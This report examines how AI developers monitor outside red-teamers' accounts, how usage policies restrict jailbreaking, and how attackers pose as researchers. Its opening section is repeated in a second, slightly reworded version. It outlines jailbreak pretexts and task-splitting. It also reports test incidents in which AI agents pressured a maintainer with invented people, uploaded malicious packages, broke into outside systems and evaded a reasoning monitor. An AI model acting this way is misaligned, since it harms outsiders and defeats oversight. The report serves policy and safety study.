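# How AI developers monitor the accounts of outside red-teamers, and what this does to independent testing

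## Red teaming on a developer's own platform

Red teaming an AI model means trying to make it fail or behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. A tester might ask a chatbot for instructions it ought to refuse, then ask again with the request presented as fiction or translated into a language the model had little training in, and record which version gets an answer. The model's developer, the company that builds it and runs the accounts people use to access it, uses refusals, filters, and monitoring of user activity as safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what these safeguards should prevent.

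The term "red teaming" comes from computer security, where a red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack its own systems as an adversary would. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI researchers use the term more broadly. The paper applies it to outsiders who test released AI systems with or without the developer's explicit consent. The US government's 2023 executive order on AI, by contrast, described red teaming as "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". Much of the trouble over testers' accounts comes from the difference between these two descriptions.

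A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model, but red-teamers can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing and search for the worst case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies this adaptability as red teaming's main advantage. However, the results depend heavily on who the testers are, what instructions they get and how many attempts they make. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little access or money.

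### Who does the testing

Developers employ their own testers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Frontier Red Team, for example. In-house testers can start before a model is finished, and they know how it works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees that in-house teams have this deep knowledge, and says outside testers bring independent methods, specialised expertise and a fresh perspective.

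Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly once people use a model in settings that nobody considered while building it. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give examples from OpenAI's own practice in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Red teamers working on the image generator DALL-E found "visual synonyms", a category of prompts that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Testing of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues also value outside experts for their independence, which reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest" and so makes people trust the results more.

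Some outside testers work under contract or by invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms for its assessors. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. In return, they may get access to early versions of a model, or versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also offers them payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and no payment depends on the result. Anthropic has used a lighter form of invitation, such as an invite-only bounty programme in 2025 for people with a record of finding jailbreaks.

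Other testers open an account, as any customer would. Nobody has chosen them or set the scope of their tests, and their only agreement with the developer is the terms that every user accepts. They have found many weaknesses in released models. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues list attacks in less-used languages, attacks by persuasion, and ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service.

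Labels for outside red-teamers are inconsistent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates first-party developers and second-party contractors from third-party evaluators, while OpenAI calls its paid assessors "third party". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research on audits described as external in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope of the work, and in some cases could veto unfavorable findings. The label "external" is therefore not very informative unless the reader also knows who chose the assessor and who could stop publication.

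Embedded assessments are a newer arrangement in which outside evaluators work without an ordinary account and get access to the developer's internal systems and staff, much as an employee would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first to March 2026, when one person from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more of these assessments, but very few people have this access. According to the paper, most third-party evaluations have run through an API, the interface a customer's software uses to send prompts to a model.

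### The account and the usage policy

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it on their own computers, where the developer can't see the tests. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and a tester's prompts and the model's answers pass through an account that the developer can monitor and shut off. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with older technologies. A researcher can study a search engine without logging in and can read many social media posts by other people, but the leading AI models require an account and show their answers only to the person who asked. AI developers therefore have more control over who studies their models than search engine and social media companies had.

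Researchers could test only open models, but their findings would then be about those models. They prefer to test the systems that millions of people use, because the risk there is immediate.

Another reason to test the public product is that only it has all of the developer's defenses against misuse. Ahmad and colleagues compare the versions of a model that a red team might receive, and write that versions from before release may lack policy enforcement and the systems for detecting and responding to misuse. A tester who wants to know whether a developer catches misuse therefore has to do things that look like misuse, on an account that the developer may well close if those systems work.

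An account may belong to one person or to an organisation with many users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, whether through its apps, its API, a cloud provider, or another company's product that uses Claude. It therefore covers a doctoral student with a personal account as well as each engineer at a large security firm. When a developer restricts an organisation's account, the restriction can affect colleagues who had no part in the test.

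A developer's usage policy lists what people may and may not do with its models, and the developer can enforce it by closing accounts. Anthropic monitors for violations and may, on suspicion alone, warn users or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that its automated systems examine what users write and how they behave. It reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people, and it lets users appeal.

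For a tester the important clauses are those on safeguards, since getting round them is the job.

- OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners case by case.
- Anthropic forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization".
- SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), from the company formerly called xAI, forbids jailbreaking and "adversarial prompting", and reserves the circumvention of safeguards for members of "an official Red Team" and holders of written consent.
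- Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids circumventing safety filters, but adds that Google may make exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, among others.

Google's wording is the most favorable to researchers, although "may" leaves the decision with Google. OpenAI's is the hardest to apply, because the same policy permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" but doesn't define the line between evaluation and unsolicited safety testing. The permission holds only if nobody uses the results to train a rival model. A researcher who measures how often a model refuses dangerous questions is arguably doing both evaluation and safety testing.

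### Two activities with one name

"Red teaming" also means using an AI model to attack other computer systems with their owners' permission. For example, a bank might hire a firm to break into its network, and the firm might have Claude write the exploit. The target is the bank's network, whereas the red teaming described so far targets the model itself.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is a trusted-access programme, one that loosens some safeguards for vetted users, usually with more monitoring. Its "Red Team Access" tier covers penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit development. Only organisations can join this tier, and each may enrol up to 75 people. The tier does not permit them to jailbreak Claude, although a reader could easily assume so from its name. The usage policy "still applies in full", including its ban on bypassing Claude's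 guardrails without authorisation.

Anthropic's rules on reporting flaws also treat website testing and model testing differently. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to sue anyone who finds a security hole in its website in good faith. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and directs reports of jailbreaks to a different email address. Anthropic says it welcomes those reports, but its promise not to sue does not cover the people who send them.

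Testing a model sometimes involves using it for penetration testing. To learn whether a model could help a criminal break into networks, evaluators give it the same kind of prompts a penetration tester would and have it try to break into practice networks.

Developers have written far more detailed rules for security work on other systems than for tests of their own models. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams that apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It also requires data retention for everyone enrolled, with limited exemptions, so that it can watch for misuse. These rules are the best available evidence of how a developer handles a declared purpose, but they do not fully fit tests of the developer's own models. A bank can vouch for a firm that tests its systems, but a person testing Claude has no separate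 owner to vouch for them, because Anthropic owns the target, runs the account and decides whether the test was allowed.

### The same words from a tester and an attacker

A good test and a real attack can use the same prompts. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer who plans to patch the code or a thief who has stolen it. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to stop attackers have caused friction for good-faith work.

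Asking users to state their purpose does not solve this problem, because an attacker can give the same answer as a legitimate tester. In *Same Request, Different Outcome*, the security company Irregular gave three leading models two prompts that asked for identical actions, including extracting secret credentials and deleting the logs that would record the activity. The prompts differed only in the user's stated purpose, and all three models refused one and complied with the other. A single pair of prompts can't establish how often a false purpose persuades models, but it does show that an unchecked statement of purpose can decide whether they comply.

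Irregular proposes that models ignore stated intent and judge the technical content on factors such as how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, and what a defender would gain. This approach makes decisions more consistent, but it cannot distinguish between two people who send the same text, and a strict version would refuse both. Irregular acknowledges another limit, that an attacker can split a harmful task into several prompts that each look innocent.

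On a help page for Daybreak, its trusted-access offering for security work, OpenAI counts dual-use activity (work that serves both defence and attack) as abuse when the user has malicious intent or lacks proper authorisation. A classifier, an automated model that labels text as likely to break the rules, cannot determine either from a prompt. The usual definition of good-faith research does not help it much either. The version that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues take from the US Department of Justice depends on the researcher's purpose, the care taken to avoid harm, and what happens to the findings afterwards.

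Tests of the model itself are, if anything, harder to judge. An honest penetration tester can at least produce a letter from the target's owner authorising the test. A jailbreak succeeds when the model gives the harmful answer, so a successful test leaves a log that looks like misuse. The reviewer has to judge intent and authorisation from the tester's identity, the pattern of activity over weeks, or what the tester told the developer in advance about purpose, methods, models and dates.

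### Who controls the access

When red teaming takes place on a developer's own platform, the reviewer works for the company under test. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that the leading developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Some of these authors have a stake in the argument because they belong to organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation. But OpenAI's published contract terms support a fair part of it. Assessors must submit work for written approval before publishing, and anything an unreleased model produces counts as confidential.

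*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who can use their own judgement about methods and findings, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. One of its questions is whether an evaluator can test adversarially without risking their access. An evaluator cannot do so on an ordinary account under a policy that forbids jailbreaking.

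Adan and colleagues applied their standard to twelve African evaluation projects and found that those controlling a test's design but not the infrastructure were never more than partially independent. I would not rely on this result, because their definition of independence includes secure access, which partly guarantees it.

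## Red teaming on a developer's own platform

Red teaming an AI model means trying to make it fail or behave harmfully, to find its weaknesses. A tester might ask a chatbot for instructions it should refuse to give, then ask again with the request framed as fiction or written in a language the model had little training in, and record which version got an answer. The model's developer is the company that builds it and runs the accounts through which people use it. The developer's safeguards include refusals, filters, and monitoring of what users do. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what these safeguards should prevent.

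The term "red team" comes from computer security, where it means a group that an organisation authorises to attack its own systems as an adversary would. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI researchers adopted the term for a broader range of testing, and uses it for outsiders who test released AI systems with or without the developer's explicit consent. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) instead quotes the US government's 2023 executive order on AI, which described red teaming as "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". Much of the trouble over testers' accounts comes from the difference between these two descriptions.

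A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, while red-teamers can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing and search for the worst case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this adaptability as red teaming's main advantage. Some testers write every prompt by hand, while others use a second AI model to generate attacks in bulk, so a single study can fill an account with requests that look like misuse. Because testers have this freedom, results depend heavily on who they are, what instructions they get and how many attempts they make. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that outside evaluators normally have limited access, information and time.

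### Who does the testing

Developers employ their own testers, such as the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These staff can start testing before a model is ready for release, and they know how it works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in-house teams have this deep knowledge, while outside testers bring independent methods, specialised expertise and a fresh perspective.

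Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot find every critical flaw without outside help, particularly once people use a model in settings that nobody considered while building it. OpenAI's experience supports this. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers working on the image generator DALL-E found "visual synonyms", a type of prompt that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and that OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Testing of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's own voice. Ahmad and colleagues also say that independent experts reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest", so people trust the results more.

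Some outside red-teamers work under contract or by invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms for its assessors. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and in return they may see early versions of a model or versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI offers them payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and payment never depends on the results. OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidentiality and accuracy. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a lighter arrangement, which invites people with a record of finding jailbreaks to earn bounties.

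Other testers open ordinary customer accounts. The developer has not chosen them or set the scope of their work, and their only agreement with it is the terms that every user accepts. Testing of released models has uncovered many weaknesses. The safe-harbour paper by Longpre and colleagues lists attacks in less-used languages, attacks by persuasion, and ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service.

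The terms for outside testers are inconsistent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates first-party developers and second-party contractors from third-party evaluators, while OpenAI calls its paid assessors "third party". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research on audits billed as external in which the developer picked the assessor, paid for the work, defined its scope and in some cases could veto unfavorable findings. Readers therefore learn little from the word "external" unless they also know who chose the assessor and who could stop publication.

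In a newer arrangement, called an embedded assessment, outside evaluators don't use an ordinary account but get access to the developer's internal systems and staff, much as an employee would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first to March 2026, when one person from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more of these assessments. Very few people get this access, though, and most third-party evaluations have run through an API, the interface by which a customer's software sends prompts to a model.

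### The account and the usage policy

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it on their own computers, where its developer can't see the tests. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so testers send prompts and receive answers through an account that the developer can monitor and shut off. Longpre and colleagues contrast this with older technologies such as search engines, which researchers can study without logging in, and social media, where they can read many posts by other people. The leading AI models require an account and show their answers only to the person who asked, which gives developers more control over who studies their systems.

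Researchers would rather test the systems that millions of people are using, because the risk there is immediate. A tester could use only open models, but the findings would then cover only those models.

Red teams also have reason to test the public product because only the released version has all of the developer's policy enforcement and systems for detecting and responding to misuse. Ahmad and colleagues compare the versions of a model that a red team might receive, and note that those from before release may lack these safeguards. A tester who wants to know whether a developer catches misuse therefore has to do things that look like misuse, on an account that the developer may well close if the safeguards work.

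An account may belong to one person or to an organisation with many users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people using its apps, businesses using its API, customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, and users of other companies' products built on Claude. It therefore covers a doctoral student with a personal account as well as each engineer at a large security firm. When a developer restricts an organisation's account, the restriction can affect colleagues who had no part in the test.

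A developer's usage policy lists what people may and may not do with its models, and the developer can enforce it by closing accounts. Anthropic monitors for violations and may warn users or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access on suspicion alone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes similar monitoring, in which automated systems examine what users write and how they behave.

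For a tester the important clauses are those on safeguards, since getting round them is the job.

- OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners case by case.
- Anthropic forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization".
- SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), from the company formerly called xAI, forbids jailbreaking and "adversarial prompting", and reserves the circumvention of safeguards for members of "an official Red Team" and holders of written consent.
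- Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids circumventing safety filters, but adds that Google may make exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, among others.

Google's wording is the most generous to researchers, although "may" leaves the decision with Google. OpenAI's wording is the hardest to apply because the policy does not define where evaluation ends and unsolicited safety testing begins. The same policy permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", provided that nobody uses the results to train a rival model, but a researcher who measures how often a model refuses dangerous questions is arguably doing both evaluation and safety testing.

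### Two activities with one name

"Red teaming" can also mean using an AI model to attack other computer systems with their owners' permission. For example, a bank might hire a firm to break into its network, and the firm might have Claude write the exploit. The target is then the bank's network, rather than the model itself as in the red teaming described so far.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is a trusted-access programme, meaning one that loosens some safeguards for vetted users, usually with more monitoring. One of its tiers is called "Red Team Access", which a reader could easily mistake for permission to red-team Claude itself. The tier covers penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit development. It is open only to organisations, each of which may enrol up to 75 people. It does not permit jailbreaking Claude, because the usage policy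 "still applies in full", including the ban on bypassing Claude's own guardrails without authorisation.

Anthropic's rules on reporting flaws have the same split. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action against someone who finds a security flaw in its website, if it judges that they acted in good faith. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and sends reports of jailbreaks to a different email address. Anthropic welcomes those reports, but its promise does not cover the people who send them.

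Evaluators sometimes test a model by having it attack other systems. To learn whether it could help a criminal break into networks, for example, they give it the same prompts a penetration tester would use and have it break into practice networks.

Developers have written far more detailed rules for security work on other systems than for tests of their own models. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams that apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It also requires data retention for everyone in the programme, with limited exemptions, so that it can watch for misuse. These rules are the best available evidence of how a developer handles a declared purpose, but they do not fully fit tests of the developer's own models. A bank can vouch for a firm that tests its systems, but when somebody tests Claude, no separate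 owner can vouch for them, because Anthropic owns the target, runs the account and decides whether it had allowed the test.

### The same words from a tester and an attacker

A good test and a real attack can consist of the same prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to patch the code or from someone looking for a way to break in. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have caused friction for good-faith work.

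Developers could ask users to state their purpose, but an attacker can give the same answer as a red-teamer. In *Same Request, Different Outcome*, the AI security company Irregular gave three leading models two prompts that asked for identical actions, including extracting secret credentials and deleting audit logs. The prompts differed only in the user's stated purpose, and all three models refused one and complied with the other. A single pair of prompts can't establish how often a stated purpose changes a model's response, but the result shows that an unverified claim can determine whether a model complies.

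Irregular would rather base refusals on technical content, judging factors such as how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, and what a defender would gain. That should make decisions more consistent, but it cannot distinguish between two people who send the same text, and a strict version would refuse both. Irregular acknowledges that an attacker can also get around this approach by splitting a harmful task into several prompts that each look innocent.

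OpenAI's definition of abuse also depends on facts that are not in the prompt. On a help page for Daybreak, its trusted-access offering for security work, OpenAI counts dual-use activity (work that serves both defence and attack) as abuse when the user has malicious intent or lacks proper authorisation. The usual definition of good-faith research has the same problem. The version that Longpre and colleagues take from the US Department of Justice depends on the researcher's purpose, the care taken to avoid harm, and what happens to the findings afterwards.

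Tests of the model itself are, if anything, harder to judge than penetration tests, where an honest tester can at least produce a letter from the target's owner. A jailbreak succeeds when the model gives the harmful answer, so a successful test looks like misuse in the log. A reviewer has to judge intent and authorisation from the tester's identity, the pattern of activity over weeks, or a stated plan, in which the tester told the developer in advance about the test's purpose, methods, models and dates.

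### Who controls the access

The reviewer works for the company under test. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that the leading developers largely control what gets evaluated, who evaluates it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Some of these authors belong to organisations that work on independent evaluation, so they have a stake in the argument. But OpenAI's published contract terms support a fair part of it. Assessors must submit their work for written approval before publishing, and anything an unreleased model produces counts as confidential.

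Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independent evaluators as those who can use their own judgement about methods and findings, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Their criteria include whether evaluators can test adversarially without risking their own access. Evaluators using ordinary accounts can't do this under a policy that forbids jailbreaking. Adan and colleagues applied their standard to twelve African evaluation projects and found that those controlling a test's design but not the infrastructure were never more than partially independent. This finding deserves only modest weight because secure access is part of their definition of independence, which partly builds in the result.

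Contractors have the developer's permission to test, and often deeper access, but the developer has the final say over what they publish. Testers with ordinary accounts can publish without asking, though the developer may then close their accounts.

These problems can arise even when a developer acts in good faith. Developers have reasons to want weaknesses found, but if one lifted its safeguards for anyone claiming to be a researcher, many people would make that claim falsely. If a developer closes the account of someone who has just published an embarrassing jailbreak, its usage policy may well have forbidden the work. But the developer wrote that policy, holds the logs and hears the appeal, so outsiders have very little evidence for judging whether it would have treated a flattering study the same way.

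## Why developers watch testers

Attackers have posed as researchers, and developers have published several cases. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators got round this by posing as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping with defensive testing.

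The operators also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and relied mostly on the open-source tools that penetration testers use. Anthropic eventually noticed them because the activity went on for so long, then spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts. Catching this group required seeing what its accounts did over days or weeks, which only the developer could do.

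### Impostors

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes two similar pretexts. A group linked to China asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system that the group had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The group then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag competition, where security students hunt for hidden data on practice systems. Gemini gave useful help, and the group kept using the story for other attacks. An Iranian state-sponsored group posed as a student finishing a university project, or as someone writing a paper on cybersecurity.

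Google concedes that the first group's prompts would have been "benign inquiries" if a real contestant had sent them. Reading the conversations also helped Google disrupt the Iranian group's wider campaign, which refusals alone would not have done. The group had pasted in a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key.

OpenAI writes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that "a meaningful share of threat activity" falls into a "gray zone", where a prompt, such as a request to translate a text or modify code, could be innocent or abusive depending on its context. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. It banned one Russian-speaking malware developer who, after ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. The developer kept returning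 to the same code across several conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of "ongoing development rather than occasional testing". The inference is reasonable for malware, but a red-teamer who spends two months refining one jailbreak would leave a similar pattern.

All of these impostors claimed to be testing or studying other computer systems. The closest published example of something resembling a study of the model itself involves a rival AI lab. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lab that sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each trying a different way to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques on a larger scale to collect material for training its own model. Until the lab began collecting that material, the log would have looked much like an automated red-teaming study.

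Impostors are a small part of the problem. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that the developer banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. The analysis shows that developers face a number of real attackers, but not how many of them posed as researchers or how many bans were mistakes.

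Outsiders also have trouble checking these reports. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained in a public post, quoted by CyberScoop, that Anthropic's 2025 espionage report contained no technical traces that defenders could look for. Anthropic replied that it shares such traces privately with companies and research labs that have agreements with it.

### Scientists with an unclear purpose

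The biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 are harder to judge because the people involved were working scientists. In May, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The proposed experiments would have altered how well the virus spreads and evades immunity. Such work can help vaccine researchers but can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

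Anthropic's investigators found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid its content by using a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after processing them. It also sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days.

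Another scientist spent weeks discussing bird flu research with Claude, but had to use Anthropic's weaker models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. In the other three cases, on a poxvirus, venoms and toxins, the classifiers let most or all of the work through. The Fox Business headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* is therefore easy to misread. Anthropic blocked only some of the work, and it wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, which did not require it to decide whether the research was dangerous.

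For highly technical biology, Anthropic wants to add to its classifiers "account and institutional signals" about who the user is, and enough stored data to detect misuse. The chikungunya case supports this. The text was consistent with vaccine research, and part of the concern came from where the work would happen.

An institution's name is still weak evidence. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the scientists and their laboratories in the five cases because publishing them could expose those people to harm. This is a good reason, but without the names, outsiders can't assess whether Anthropic judged the cases correctly.

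### Accounts in the wrong hands

Even after a developer has checked a tester's identity, someone else may be using the account. An account with loosened safeguards is especially valuable to a thief. Anthropic explains that criminals can sell a stolen API key, the credential that lets software use an account, or run their own attacks at the victim's expense. The key also helps hide who they are, because their activity is logged under the owner's account.

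A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, so the activist's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' owners. Criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks.

Thieves have also targeted evaluators. A Russian-speaking group broke into an AI vendor's automated evaluation system, stole its keys for several developers' models, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group wanted privileged access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. The theft still shows that testers' credentials are at risk.

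Account sharing creates a similar problem without any theft. The account behind the poxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had Claude draft the whole application in about an hour. Anthropic would have learned nothing about that customer by checking the account holder's identity.

Red-teamers' accounts are probably among the hardest to protect this way. If a thief uses a retailer's key to scan government networks, the change is obvious. A penetration tester's account already has a history of attack prompts, so a thief's prompts may not stand out. The developer would have to notice something else, such as a login from a new country or a target that the tester never mentioned.

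### Honest tests that harmed outsiders

Testers can also endanger other people without meaning to. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times using seven models. The AI agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, and AISI let them use the internet to download tools. As a trusted partner, AISI could also switch off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

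In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

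The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which was testing the model for Meta, that "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The model, Muse Spark, then exploited a security flaw in what CTV News describes as a third-party service. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta promised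 to publish more once it had established the facts. According to Willison (2026), Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during another test that Irregular ran.

The fullest company account is Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in its own pre-release testing. One outside partner had built all the test environments. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found that in the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a real security company's database.

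Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic could not have found the January incident seven months later if it had deleted its records, which is a strong practical argument for keeping them.

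### What account monitoring would have caught

Account monitoring caught the impostors, but often late. The Chinese group had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic detected it, and people using stolen keys had weeks of access before they were caught. Developers' threat reports describe only the attackers that developers found, so nobody can use them to work out how many went undetected.

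Better isolation would probably have prevented most of the accidents. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and the same probably applies to Meta's. But isolation can also fail. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts these configuration errors with an incident at OpenAI, in which an agent reached the internet on its own by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

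AISI's case is different because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber exercises. It is also building monitoring that can flag or block an agent's out-of-scope actions as they happen.

Anthropic studied three of its own incidents in depth and found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three. But the tests ran without such classifiers, as is normal for cyber evaluations. Another monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

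Useful monitoring would have checked whether an agent was about to interact with a system outside the test. Looking for malicious users would have helped little, since the testers had no bad intentions. A developer can run this check, but the tester can also do it without giving the developer the whole study.

### Whether known researchers need the same scrutiny

People who use their real names and have relevant careers can still misuse a model. Anthropic identified two operators in a Chinese espionage operation as undergraduates, one of whom had been an intern at a security company. An attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. A developer that stopped monitoring anyone with a record of reporting flaws could have exempted that attacker.

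Still, many of the people in these cases worked hard to hide who or where they were, using false identities, anonymous email addresses, stolen keys and connections routed through other countries. A researcher who gives the developer a name, an institution and a plan has disclosed what these users hid. To justify giving both groups the same scrutiny, a developer would need to show how often such researchers turn out to be attackers, and that rate can't be calculated from a count of banned accounts.

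Developers still have good reason to keep security logs for known researchers and to look for signs that someone else has taken over an account, because someone can steal an honest researcher's account and even a well-intentioned test can go wrong. They have much less reason to treat a jailbreak prompt as evidence of malice when the researcher said in advance that they would send it.

The level of scrutiny should also depend on which systems a test can reach. The accidents happened in tests that a government institute and an established security company had designed or run, with agents that could act on the internet for hours. Developers trust a doctoral student typing jailbreaks into a chat window less than either organization, but the student has far less opportunity to break into another company's systems by mistake.

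## How testers are admitted and what each programme permits

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* explains that people can open a developer account and use Claude through the API without contacting the company first. But an ordinary account doesn't give them permission to jailbreak the model, and neither do most of the programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run for outsiders. Some offer free credits, some pay for findings, and others loosen a model's safeguards so that security staff or biologists can use it in their own work. Google's and SpaceXSI's usage policies also allow for exceptions.

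### Research credits and labelled accounts

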